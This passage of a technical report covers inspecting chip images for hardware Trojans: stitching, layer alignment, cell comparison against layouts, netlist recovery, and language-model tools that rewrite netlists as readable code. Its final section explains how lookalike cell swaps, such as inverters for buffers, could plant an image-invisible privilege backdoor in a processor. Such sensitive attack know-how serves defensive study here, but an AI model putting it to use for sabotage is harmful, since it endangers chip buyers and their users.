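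The breaks from a four-pixel error are fairly easy to recognise because they lie in a straight line along the seam and affect many neighbouring wires at once, which a deliberate alteration is unlikely to do. Software can also look for violations of the factory's design rules, such as a wire that suddenly becomes narrower than the minimum. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers had used neural networks to detect joining errors but not to do the joining.

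An eight-pixel error passes these checks, so the software needs an irregular feature to align the tiles, such as a bend or the end of a wire. Botero and colleagues describe a method that uses flaws left by the delayering, such as specks of residue. No two specks are alike, so one that appears in both tiles shows how to align them.

The most convincing way to check whether a wire is really broken at a seam is to take a new image centred on that seam. If the wire is whole in the new image, the error came from joining the tiles. The laboratory must take this image before it removes the layer, so the software should join the tiles as they arrive. *An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (2021) describes a system that does this by matching each new image to the earlier ones. Where an overlap contains nothing to match, the software can use the predicted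 position of the stage instead. The report should mark these joins, because their alignment depends only on the accuracy of the stage.

### Lining up the layers

To follow a signal from one wiring layer to another, the analyst has to align the finished pictures of the layers. They never fit exactly, because the operator takes the die out between layers and puts it back at a slightly different angle, and each scan has its own small distortions. Pictures taken from the back of the die are mirror images of those taken from the wiring side, so the laboratory has to flip one set before combining them.

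Software aligns the images of neighbouring layers by picking points that should coincide, usually vias and the places where they meet a wire, and stretching one image to fit the other. Botero and colleagues report that design rule checks and a human operator then confirm the alignment.

If wires repeat every 32 nm, misaligning the image of a layer by 16 nm puts its vias over gaps, where they appear to connect to nothing. A 32 nm error puts the vias on neighbouring wires, so the images show connections that do not exist on the chip. Analysts can detect the 16 nm error by counting the vias that lack metal at one or both ends. If hundreds of vias in one area miss their wires in the same direction, the alignment is wrong. If one via misses while those around it fit, the analyst should look at the same spot on a second chip.

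If the software can stretch the image freely around every via, it could pull a displaced via back onto its wire and erase the evidence of the displacement. Spacing the anchor points widely and allowing only gradual distortion between them makes this much less likely.

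## Comparing the images with the layout

Overlaying a finished image on the layout and subtracting one from the other leaves differences at almost every edge on the die, even where the chip matches the design. Corners that are sharp in the layout are round on the die, the brightness drifts across the image, and a misalignment of one pixel leaves a thin line along every shape. A real alteration would be hard to find among millions of these harmless differences.

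### Earlier methods

Researchers first simplified the comparison by limiting it to the active areas, the regions of silicon that form the transistors. Dorschel and colleagues recount that, from 2015 onwards, several groups compared these areas with those on another chip or in the layout. With this method, the laboratory has to expose and photograph only one layer.

Vashistha and colleagues (2018) took fast images of the back of a suspect chip and a trusted one and compared them by structural similarity, a measure that combines how well brightness, contrast and pattern agree in small windows of two images. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) describes the steps of this approach. Software joins and cleans up the images of both chips, then compares them and marks suspected areas on a map. The smallest change the lecture lists is a NAND gate turned into a NOR gate.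 Many harmless differences cancel out because both chips were made in the same factory and imaged with the same microscope, but few buyers have a trusted chip to compare against.

*EVHA* (2022) describes a system that works from the layout. It counts the cells in each row of the image and raises a warning if the number differs from the layout's. It then converts the image to black and white, lays it over the layout, draws a box around each element of a cell in both, and measures how far the boxes overlap. The count is a quick test for an extra cell, but it stays the same when a gate is replaced by another of the same width, so only the overlap can reveal the replacement. The overlap measurement has to allow for the differences between drawn and manufactured shapes, which also make subtraction fail.

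A cell-by-cell comparison largely avoids this difficulty by using the layout only to find where each cell is and what type it should be. The reference pattern for each type comes from the die, where the same type usually occurs hundreds or thousands of times. All the copies were made in the same factory, prepared in the same way and imaged with the same microscope, so an unmodified cell closely resembles the others of its type.

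### Finding each cell in the picture

The most thoroughly documented comparison of this kind is by Puschner and colleagues, who used back-side images and reduced layout files. Their program reads the layout file and lists the name and outline of every cell. It distinguishes filler cells from working cells by the word "FILL" in their names.

The program must then find each cell in the joined images. On the team's 28 nm chip, the average cell covers 0.66 µm², so a shift of half a micrometre would put much of the cut-out on a neighbouring cell. Before that, an operator works out the orientation of the joined images. In the team's example, they were mirrored and a quarter turn away from the layout.

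Shifting, turning and scaling the layout did not make it fit, because small errors in joining the tiles had stretched the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. The team therefore used a perspective transformation, which can turn a rectangle into any four-sided shape with straight edges and no inward corner:

x′ = (ax + by + c) ÷ (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) ÷ (gx + hy + 1)

Here (x, y) is a position in the layout, and (x′, y′) is the matching position in the picture. The formulas contain eight unknowns. Each corner of the chip gives two equations, so the operator can determine all eight unknowns by marking the four corners in the picture.

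A transformation that fits the corners can still be wrong in the middle. According to the instructions for *ChipSuite*, the program that the emsec team published, the operator should therefore inspect about every fifth tile and note how far the outlines are offset from the visible cells. The program estimates the corrections for the tiles in between.

Software then cuts out each cell with a small margin. Designers place the same cell upright, upside down or mirrored, so the software puts every cut-out in the same orientation before comparing it with others.

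### Testing fillers and working cells

At filler positions, the program looks for vias that should not be there. It suppresses noise, keeps only the brightest pixels and searches for round spots of the expected size. It also checks that each spot contrasts with its surroundings.

The operator decides how much bright material should trigger an alarm. emsec recommends starting with a threshold near zero, so that almost everything triggers an alarm, and raising it slowly until ordinary fillers no longer do. It also advises against spending more than a day on the settings. The result therefore depends partly on the operator's judgement. If the threshold is too high, an added cell with few or faint vias would not trigger an alarm.

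All working cells have vias, so the program must check whether each cell's vias form the right pattern. In the original method, it uses the first cell it encounters with each name as the template and calculates how well every other cell with that name correlates with it. A cell that is named as a NAND gate but looks like a NOR gate should score badly. If the template is dusty or altered, the good cells will score badly instead, but the unusually large number of alarms will at least suggest a problem.

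Some cell types differ by only one or two vias, so their images still correlate strongly. For these, the team added a second comparison, in which the program masks everything except the vias and then correlates the masked images.

A person reviews the cells the program flags. In interactive mode, the program shows each flagged cell with several processed versions of its image, and the reviewer either dismisses it with a keystroke or saves a picture of the whole tile with the cell highlighted. The program can also run unattended and collect all the flagged cells in a web page for later review. Many alarms are easy to dismiss because the picture shows a speck of dirt, but the cell underneath remains unchecked until somebody finds a clear view of it.

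### Forty changes on four chips

Puschner and colleagues tested this procedure on chips from four process nodes. Thorben Moos, a team member, had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. According to Ruhr University Bochum, he made small changes to the files, and his colleagues searched for the changes without knowing where they were or what they looked like. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office also took part.

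Puschner and colleagues made ten changes at random positions in each file. In four of them, the file has a filler where the chip has a working cell, so the chip appears to contain an addition. In the other six, the file has a different working cell of the same size, so the chip appears to contain a replacement. (One of the team's slides gives six additions and four replacements, but the results and the description published with the images both give four and six.) In total, 40 of 3,410,580 cells were wrong, or about one in 85,000.

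The team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, removed the rest with choline hydroxide, a liquid that etches silicon, and photographed the cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
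| False alarms among fillers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms among working cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Computing | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 additions. The three it missed were among the six replacements on the 28 nm chip. These results estimate sensitivity, the probability that an analysis finds an alteration present in the chip examined, but they rest on very few cases. Finding three out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 12% and 88%. The search found all 18 replacements on the three older chips, but a method that finds only 85% of such changes would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

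False alarms did not increase steadily as the features became smaller. The 65 nm chip produced only six, while the 90 nm chip, with the largest features and the fewest cells, produced 136. The condition of the sample and image quality evidently matter a great deal. Puschner and colleagues attribute 161 of the 517 false alarms, almost a third, to dust or debris. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, expects a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

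Imaging the four chips took about 146 hours and computing took about 14, not counting the time spent preparing the samples or adjusting the program. Imaging time per square millimetre did not simply follow feature size. It ranged from about 12 hours on the 65 nm chip to 50 hours on the 40 nm chip.

### What random changes on small chips leave out

Puschner and colleagues conclude that, with good enough images, the method is highly accurate and will scale to large chips. The accuracy claim is fair for the changes they tested, which exchanged cells at random. According to Dorschel and colleagues, two cell types in the 28 nm library with the same width and different functions share about half their via positions on average. A random exchange therefore usually moves many vias. An attacker who knows the library can instead choose a pair that looks almost or completely identical, so 37 out of 40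 is probably too optimistic for such an attack.

The score is too pessimistic in one respect. A Trojan with a trigger and a payload normally needs several altered cells, and finding any one of them is enough to flag the chip. If a method has a 50% chance of finding each altered cell, independently of the others, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of ten. An attacker who uses only lookalike cells removes this advantage, because the method will tend to miss them all for the same reason.

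The altered layout files are a reasonable substitute for altered chips as long as only the cells matter. But a cell that a foundry actually added would need wires to connect it to the rest of the circuit, which would provide further evidence. The paper's abstract, as circulated by the cryptology research association IACR (2022), accurately describes the changes as surrogates for inserted Trojans, since none of the 40 changes formed a working Trojan.

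The team did not compare any metal layers, so it would have missed a change that only rerouted a wire. Comparing the wiring requires more photographs, and software has to trace the outline of every wire before it can compare the shapes. Dorschel and colleagues describe this as a harder problem and a subject of continuing research.

The largest area examined in the study was about 2 mm². The compute die in Huawei's 910B covers 666 mm², almost 700 times the area examined on the 28 nm chip. The comparison software can process more tiles, and many computers can share the work, but it is unclear whether a laboratory can keep such a large surface clean, flat and in sharp focus throughout. The study also adjusted its thresholds to these images, so the same program may produce a different balance of misses and false alarms on a new chip.

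### A typical cell built from fifty

When one cell serves as the template for its type, any dirt or blur on that cell affects every comparison. Dorschel and colleagues instead used a typical cell built from many copies as the template, and tested this approach on the same images.

The program first reduces each cell to a set of points marking the centres of its vias. On the three older chips, it finds the vias by keeping only pixels above a fixed brightness. The 28 nm images were too noisy for this, so the program gradually lowers the brightness threshold instead. Bright regions appear separately, then merge with their neighbours as the threshold falls. Regions caused by noise merge almost immediately, while a via stays separate over a wide range of thresholds, even in a darker part of the image.

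To build the typical cell, the program selects 50 copies of a type at random. For each pair of copies, it tries every shift that places at least one via of the first on a via of the second, and keeps the shift with the most matches. Two vias match if they are less than half the chip's structure size apart. After aligning all the copies, the program keeps each via that appears in a majority of them and places it at the centre of its cluster.

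The vote removes noise effectively. Suppose each copy has an independent 20% chance of a smudge that looks like a via in the same place. The chance that this false via appears in more than half of 50 copies is less than one in a million. The vote is much weaker for a rare type. If the die has only three copies, two dirty ones can form the majority, so a person has to check these patterns. The researchers checked every pattern by eye and against further copies, and had to correct fewer than 10%. The checked patterns can be reused for other chips made with the same library.

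The program then scores how similar two sets of vias are:

overlap = matched vias ÷ all distinct vias in the two cells

A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The paper mostly gives one minus this score, so that 0 means identical. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 12 vias in matching positions. One version has two vias that the other lacks, and each has one via that is out of place. In total, 12 of the 16 distinct vias match, so the overlap score is 0.75.

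To search for Trojans, the program compares each cell with the pattern for the type named in the layout and with the patterns for other types of the same width. It raises an alarm if another type fits better by a sufficient margin. The original method raised an alarm whenever a cell looked sufficiently unlike its template. The change helps because a speck that resembles a via lowers a cell's overlap with every pattern by a similar amount, so the correct type should still fit best. The program also ignores vias outside the cell's area, because the cut-outs usually include a few from neighbouring cells.

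On the 24 replaced cells from the first study, the new method missed none.

| Chip | Replacements found, template method | Replacements found, via positions | False alarms, template method | False alarms, via positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

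The 28 nm result is the most important because the method found the three replacements the first search had missed and cut false alarms by almost three quarters. The comparison did not cover the 16 added cells, but the original filler test had already found all of them. Using that test for fillers and via positions for working cells would therefore have found all 40 changes.

However, this is weaker evidence than the original search. Becker, Moos and Christof Paar worked on both studies and had already published pictures of altered cells in the first, so the second was hardly a blind test. The number of cases is also still small. A method that misses 12% of replacements would have about a 5% chance of finding all 24.

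The new method did much worse on false alarms at 65 nm, raising more than 5,000 compared with six for the old one. Those images contain bright flaws that the program wrongly identified as vias. They also show a strong contrast between the silicon and the insulating trenches around the transistors. A method that compares whole pictures can use this contrast, but it is lost when the program reduces a cell to points. By Dorschel and colleagues' own figures, the new method reduced false alarms on two of the four chips, not three as they write, since the number at 40 nm rose from 11 to 16.

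They recommend using both methods together because the two fail for different reasons. The laboratory then has to decide what to do when only one of them flags a cell. If it reviews every cell that either method flags, it will miss fewer alterations but will have to look at all 5,000 false alarms on a chip like the 65 nm one. If it reviews only cells that both flag, it will have far fewer to look at, but this rule would still have missed the three replacements at 28 nm.

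The analysis still takes little computing time. For the 28 nm chip, finding the vias took 20 hours on a laptop, building and comparing the patterns took up to two and a half hours, and searching for Trojans took one hour. The researchers also estimate two to four hours of manual review per chip.

### Reviewing the alarms on a billion cells

A reviewer can check a few hundred false alarms in an afternoon, but the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of cells. At the density of the 28 nm chip, a die the size of the 910B's would hold about a billion cells. The table scales the results from each of the four chips to that number. It includes the false alarms from the filler test in both cases and assumes that a reviewer needs ten seconds per picture.

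| Rate taken from | False alarms, template method | Hours of review | False alarms, via positions | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm chip | 300,000 | 830 | 66,000 | 180 |
| 65 nm chip | 10,500 | 29 | more than 8.7 million | more than 24,000 |
| 40 nm chip | 16,000 | 45 | 22,000 | 61 |
| 28 nm chip | 245,000 | 680 | 74,000 | 200 |

At the 28 nm rates, one person would need about 17 working weeks with the template method and five with via positions. That is tedious but feasible, especially if several people share the work. At the worst rate, the review would take one person about 12 years, so the laboratory would have to take better images or change the method. The rates for the four chips differ so much that a laboratory cannot predict the review time for a new chip from its process node. It can measure the rate with little effort by running the comparison on the first few square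 millimetres before it images the rest.

Dorschel and colleagues sort the alarms by how much better the named type fits each cell than the best alternative does, and suggest that the reviewer start with the cells where the named type compares worst. For a given number of review hours, this should give the lowest miss rate that the method can achieve. They found it impractical to calculate how many cells a person must review to reach a target miss rate, because that would require knowing precisely how the rarest errors are distributed. A buyer can therefore specify the amount of review in a contract but cannot derive a guaranteed sensitivity from it.

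Grouping the alarms by position also helps. A speck of dust covering eight neighbouring cells may cause eight alarms, but the reviewer can deal with them all in one picture.

For alterations in the masks, checking against a second chip remains effective at this scale. If dirt and noise cause 74 false alarms per million cells at random, the chance that the same cell triggers one on both chips is about five in a billion. However, if the program detects a particular alteration half the time, it will detect it on both chips only a quarter of the time. When an alarm occurs on only one chip, it is therefore safer for the reviewer to look at the same cell on the other chip than to discard the alarm.

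The reviewer can also make mistakes. Suppose a Trojan consists of ten altered cells, and the program flags all of them along with 74,000 false alarms. Only about one picture in 7,400 then shows a real alteration, so a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each picture sees one about every 20 hours. Someone who has dismissed thousands of specks may well dismiss a real alteration too. The four-chip study had only 517 false alarms for 37 real finds, so it gives little idea of how people would perform at this scale.

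A buyer can measure how reliably a laboratory finds changes by repeating Moos's method. Someone both sides trust alters a hundred cells in the laboratory's copy of the layout file, keeps the list of changes secret and records the hashes of the original and altered files. The laboratory then searches the chip as usual. If it reports all hundred changes, its sensitivity to that kind of change is probably at least 97% for this chip, these images and these reviewers. Each altered cell should be replaced with one that looks similar, as an attacker would do, because most random replacements would be easy to find.

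## Recovering the circuit when no layout is available

A buyer with no layout file can still ask the laboratory to work out the circuit from the images and produce a netlist like the one from which the layout was drawn. Unlike a cell-by-cell comparison, this requires the laboratory to photograph every wiring layer as well as the cells. Software then has to identify nearly every wire and via correctly without a drawing of where they should be.

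### From pictures to a list of gates

Software first labels the parts of each image, a step called segmentation. On the wiring layers, it separates metal from insulation and finds the vias. On the lowest layers, it outlines the doped silicon and the strips that switch the transistors on and off.

The next step is to identify the cells. With a cell library, software can search the images for each known pattern. Without one, it can group cells that look alike, as Hepp and colleagues describe, so the analyst works out the function only once per group. Karadağ and colleagues describe a third method, in which software identifies individual transistors and looks for arrangements that form a known gate.

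Each type of cell has its inputs and outputs in fixed places. Starting from an output, the software follows the metal through wires and vias until it reaches the inputs of other cells. The connected metal is electrically one point, called a net. The netlist records each cell, its type and the nets connected to it.

Here is the netlist of an invented circuit that controls access to a chip's test port. The port should open if the password is right and the chip is not locked, or if the chip is still in the factory.

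| Gate | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | NOT | locked | n1 |
| G2 | AND | password, n1 | n2 |
| G3 | OR | n2, factory | access |

In one line, access = (password AND NOT locked) OR factory.

Suppose that net n1 rises from G1 through a via, crosses the chip on the second wiring layer and comes down to G2 through another via. If the software misses the second via, G1 drives a wire that leads nowhere, and G2 has an input that nothing drives. The recovered circuit is then wrong whichever value the analyst assumes for that input. If the analyst assumes 1, access = password OR factory, so locking the chip has no effect, which looks exactly like a backdoor. If the analyst assumes 0, access = factory, and the password never works.

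This mistake is fairly easy to catch, because a finished design should have no undriven inputs and software can list any in the recovered netlist. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that such consistency checks may correct some errors with less effort than further work on the images. A misidentified cell is harder to notice. If the software mistakes G2 for an OR gate, every input still has a driver, and the netlist describes a plausible circuit that opens the port of any unlocked chip without a password.

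### How software recognises wires and cells

The simplest method is thresholding, which counts everything brighter than a chosen value as metal. It works when the materials differ clearly in brightness. Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020), in *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, show how it fails on the transistor layer of a smart card chip. The image contained three materials, but a count of pixels at each brightness had only two peaks because noise had blurred two of the materials together. Filtering the image produced three peaks, so they could set the boundaries between them. They found metal easy to separate, but on the transistor layer, noise could merge neighbouring shapes and change the function of the recovered circuit. They preferred software to split shapes too readily rather than join them.

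Template matching compares parts of the image with stored patterns. It works much better for standard cells, which repeat exactly, than for wires, which can take any route.

To train a neural network to find wires, an analyst marks them by hand on some of the images, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the marks. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) rates networks such as U-Net, a common design for this task, above traditional image processing. Marking images is slow, so to get more examples, researchers also rotate and brighten the marked images they have, or generate artificial ones from layout files, which already show where the wires are. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes how several companies can train a shared network without showing one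 another their images.

Unsupervised methods look for structure in the images without needing marked examples. Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on other pictures, often ordinary photographs, and adapts it to chip images.

A network trained on one chip tends to do badly on the next because it has learned how wires look in one set of images. Another chip may have different metals and wire widths, and another laboratory will use a different microscope, voltage and method of removing the layers. Even two layers of the same chip can differ so much that a network trained on one does badly on the other. Training on many chips is the obvious remedy, but few research groups have images of more than a handful, and legal limits on sharing images make it hard to get more.

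### Counting broken connections instead of pixels

Researchers often report the share of pixels that a program labels correctly. For recovering a circuit, this number can be badly misleading.

The share of pixels that software labels correctly does not measure whether it has recovered the connections correctly. Suppose an image is 4,096 pixels on each side and filled with wires that repeat every eight pixels. If the software draws every wire one pixel too wide, about an eighth of the image is wrong, but every connection is still correct. A 32-pixel bridge between two wires, if it is the only mistake, merges two separate nets while leaving 99.9998% of the image correct.

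A better measure counts electrically significant differences: opens, shorts, and wires that the software wrongly added or missed. Dividing this count by the number of wires gives an error rate. Karadağ and colleagues recommend this measure but report that few researchers have adopted it.

Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) used it in *SAMSEM*, probably the most informative test so far. They adapted Segment Anything Model 2, a general image model from Meta, to chip wiring. Their images covered 48 wiring layers of 14 chips, with structures from about 20 to 200 nm. They trained the model on images of seven chips, then tested it on other images of those chips and on images of the other seven.

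| Method | Pixels correct, familiar chips | Errors per 100 wires, familiar chips | Pixels correct, new chips | Errors per 100 wires, new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 97.2% | 0.72 | 95.9% | 5.53 |
| U-Net | 96.6% | 4.44 | 90.7% | 44.90 |
| Earlier adaptation of Meta's first model | 96.1% | 5.98 | 93.4% | 27.16 |
| Unsupervised method | 93.9% | 14.69 | 91.1% | 22.25 |

On familiar chips, SAMSEM and U-Net differ by less than one percentage point in pixel accuracy but by a factor of six in electrical errors. Ranking methods by pixel accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. A simplified version of SAMSEM labelled only 95.4% of pixels correctly, fewer than U-Net, but made 286 electrical errors compared with U-Net's 1,618.

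Part of SAMSEM's advantage comes from working at two scales. Meta's model accepts images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Shrinking a large microscope image to that size makes neighbouring wires run together. Cutting it into small patches leaves some with only metal or only insulation, and the model marked wires that did not exist on these patches. SAMSEM processes the image both ways and picks the cleaner result for each patch. If both results are full of specks, it flags the patch for a person to inspect.

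Gehrmann and colleagues also changed the training to penalise false breaks and joins as well as wrong pixels. This cut the errors on familiar chips from 323 to 263 but slightly raised them on new chips, from 789 to 838, so the benefit is uncertain.

One image accounts for 92 of the 263 errors on familiar chips, because the hand-drawn reference was slightly misaligned with the image. The images of the new chips were also worse. Some had dark halos around the vias, and on others the preparation had torn out vias or stripped wires down to their outlines. In places, even the people who drew the reference could not tell whether two wires touched. Some of the rise in the error rate from 0.72 to 5.53 therefore reflects poor images rather than unfamiliar chips.

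SAMSEM handles only wires. Gehrmann and colleagues leave out vias because, they argue, other methods find them reliably. That seems optimistic for poor images. When Dorschel and colleagues looked for vias on a 65 nm chip, bright flaws caused thousands of false alarms.

### What is left for people to correct

Suppose a chip has a million nets, each made of ten pieces of wire. At 0.72 errors per 100 wires, the netlist starts with 72,000 errors. If an analyst can find and correct one every 30 seconds, the work takes 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. At 5.53 errors per 100 wires, it takes more than two years, and over 40% of the nets contain at least one error if the errors fall at random. The wire counts and correction time are invented, but the example shows why a laboratory will usually mark some images of the new chip by hand and train on those first. When Gehrmann and colleagues trained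 on images from all 14 chips, the error rate on other images of those chips was 0.62 per 100 wires.

The computation also takes a long time. SAMSEM needs 0.92 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor for a 512 × 512-pixel patch. A square millimetre at 4 nm per pixel contains about 238,000 patches, so one layer would take about 61 hours, much longer than a multi-beam microscope needs to photograph it. Running several processors in parallel would shorten this.

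Karadağ and colleagues expect automatic recognition to keep needing manual correction. They recommend software that reports its confidence level and prompts the operator for help where confidence is low. A buyer should ask how many corrections the laboratory made and how it looked for errors, because a netlist with no corrections probably wasn't checked.

Published research is of little help to a buyer comparing laboratories. Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 31 came with published software, images or other materials. The reviewers spent at least six hours on a set of materials before giving up on it. Eighteen papers had working tools and testable results, and the reviewers reproduced the key results of seven. They emphasise that this is 4% of all the papers reviewed, but it is also 39% of the testable ones. Most failures came from missing images, netlists or scoring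 programs, so they are not evidence that the original results were wrong.

Only 7% of papers with industry authors and 10% of those with defence ties published their materials, compared with 19% of the rest. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the methods of the organisations most likely to take on such an analysis. Gehrmann and colleagues released their trained model but could not legally release the images of 13 of their 14 chips. A buyer's laboratory can still run the model on its own images and count the errors.

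### Testing the netlist against a trusted one

A buyer who can't get the layout may still be able to get a trusted netlist, because a netlist reveals much less about the foundry's process. For a chip like the Baochip-1x, the published circuit description can serve the same purpose.

An equivalence checker represents both circuits as mathematical formulas and tries to prove that no input makes their outputs differ. If an input does, the checker gives it as an example. For the test port with the missed via, the example would be a correct password entered on a locked chip outside the factory. The trusted circuit refuses access, while the recovered one may grant it. The analyst can then trace the signals back to the place on the images where the two circuits differ.

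Unlike electrical testing, a proof covers every input, including the rare one that triggers a Trojan. But a single recognition error makes the proof fail, so the analyst has to correct these errors before relying on the result. Proofs also become much harder as circuits grow, so engineers usually have to divide a large design into parts and match them one by one.

### Finding functional blocks

Without a trusted netlist, the analyst has to work out what the gates do, usually by first dividing them into groups. Gates in the same block tend to connect mostly to one another and often lie close together on the die. The bits of a stored 32-bit number usually share a control signal and have similar logic around them. Software can then compare each group with a library of known blocks, such as adders and counters. Loops in which a stored value affects its own next value help identify the control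 logic.

Karadağ and colleagues write that almost all of these methods assume an error-free netlist, and they call that assumption unrealistic for netlists recovered from images. A good result on a netlist from design software may therefore not hold for one recovered from microscope images.

Attempts to join all the steps on real chips date back to at least 2020. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) describes assembling large images, recovering the design from a physical chip and dividing it into blocks to identify one that performs elliptic-curve cryptography. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (Lippmann, Bette and colleagues, 2022) reports on RESEC, a project of the chip maker Infineon with the Technical University of Munich, Fraunhofer EMFT and the equipment maker Raith. The project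 aimed to develop a complete process for chips at 40 nm and below. The partners demonstrated it on a design with experimental Trojans and called the work an interim stage.

Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, credit RESEC with advances in sample preparation, image recognition and netlist analysis. The project is good evidence that an industrial group could connect these steps, but a demonstration on one design does not give a detection rate for unknown Trojans.

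### Language models that rewrite netlists

Large language models can now do part of the interpretation. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a method, LOCA, that turns a netlist back into the kind of code a designer writes, in which a counter is one short line instead of dozens of gates. The paper presents LOCA as an attack on a designer's secrets, but an inspector could use it too. *RTLREX* (2026) describes another framework with the same aim.

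LOCA first divides the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related one-bit memory cells. A separate AI agent rewrites each piece as compact code. A checker then either proves that the code matches the gates or returns a counterexample, in which case the agent may try again. Other agents combine the pieces, and the checker compares the finished code with the original netlist. How the netlist is divided matters a great deal, as none of the four other methods led to a successful recovery.

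Efe and colleagues counted a run as successful if the code was provably equivalent to the netlist and eliminated more than 60% of the netlist's basic logic operations. They tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of them, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. Overall, LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 for the whole-netlist method. With the low-cost model Claude Haiku 5.5, the median run cost less than a dollar.

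The researchers had used many of these circuits to develop their instructions to the models, so their five new designs are a fairer test. On these designs, Haiku succeeded in 20 of 25 runs with LOCA and 20 of 50 attempts on the whole netlist. GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 14 of 15 and 34 of 50, respectively. The gain from LOCA is still substantial but much smaller than in the main result.

In an experiment that closely resembles a search for a Trojan, they altered a publicly known serial controller in four places. Given the whole netlist of the original, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered readable code in four of five attempts, but for the altered version it returned little more than a copy of the gates all five times. It had probably recognised the original rather than worked it out from the netlist. LOCA with Haiku recovered the altered version in all three runs. It could not have passed by recalling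 the clean design, because the checker would have rejected code that did not match the altered netlist. The check also prevents agents from removing a Trojan while tidying the code, since code equivalent to the netlist must still contain it.

However, the proof does not rule out errors in the netlist. If recognition missed a via or mistook an AND gate for an OR gate, LOCA will produce neat code with the same mistake. Its test netlists were small, and they came from design software and had no such errors. The largest that LOCA handled successfully had 4,909 gates, or 20,794 with an earlier version of the method, while the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined has almost 1.5 million cells.

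### Searching for circuits that nobody has documented

The hardest use of a netlist is to look for something that should not be in the circuit when there is no trusted design to compare it with. Translating the netlist into readable code helps. In tests on one 105-gate circuit, the language model Haiku correctly answered 44% of questions about the circuit's behaviour when given versions close to the netlist, and 82–87% when given compact code.

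Efe and colleagues also added circuits that kept a design from working properly until it received a secret sequence of inputs, a mechanism much like a Trojan's trigger. Haiku recovered the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 attempts. This is impressive, but Haiku did not have to determine whether a sequence existed, and the largest original circuit had 882 gates.

An analyst does not know in advance whether there is anything to find, and an ordinary chip contains many circuits that are missing from its public documents. Makers include test logic, debugging ports, spare gates for later repairs and features that they switch off before sale. Suppose the analyst finds a circuit that compares an input with a fixed 64-bit number. It could be the password check of a repair port or the trigger of a Trojan, and the gates might be identical in both cases. The difference is what the designer intended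 and told the customer, so someone has to ask the designer and judge whether the answer is believable.

Karadağ and colleagues found that this last step, working out what a recovered circuit is for, still depends on manual analysis by experts. Automatic searches do best with Trojans that resemble earlier ones. *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing network HiPEAC, warns that standard detection methods identify only known Trojans and describes comparison with a trusted reference as the newer approach.

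An attacker can also build the trigger from counters and comparators that the chip needs anyway, which avoids adding a separate, suspicious block. Every gate then has a legitimate purpose, and only a particular combination of events causes harm. If the search finds nothing, the laboratory still cannot certify that the chip has no hidden function, and a buyer has reason to distrust a report that does so. The laboratory can list the blocks it identified, the share of gates it could not explain and the kinds of Trojan it looked for.

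## Alterations that the images do not show

An analyst can find an alteration only if it changes something in the images or in the circuit recovered from them. Some alterations do not change any visible shape. Examining more chips in the same way does not help, because these alterations are invisible on all of them.

### Cells that look alike

Images from the back of a die show each cell mainly as a pattern of vias, so two cell types with vias in the same places look the same. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs in the libraries of the four chips that Puschner and colleagues had photographed. They compared the typical via pattern of each type, which they also use to detect Trojans, with the patterns of all other types that have the same width but a different function.

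| Process node | Pairs with identical vias | Cells in these pairs | Average overlap of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR | 0.35 |
| 65 nm | 0 | None (the closest pair scores 0.97) | 0.37 |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 | 0.37 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four of buffer and inverter, one of XOR and XNOR | 0.50 |

A buffer passes its input unchanged, while an inverter reverses it. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 if they are equal. So in all seven pairs, one cell always outputs the opposite of the other.

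Reversing one signal can be enough to defeat a security check. In the invented test-port circuit from the previous section, replacing the NOT gate G1 with a buffer would make the port accept the password only on locked chips. Dorschel and colleagues tried such replacements in layouts of Ibex, an openly available processor design. Replacing two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, and no wires had to be moved. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but the published images show nearly all the cell types involved.

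This backdoor is always active, so a test program that tries to read protected memory would expose it. Hiding it behind a trigger would require replacing considerably more cells.

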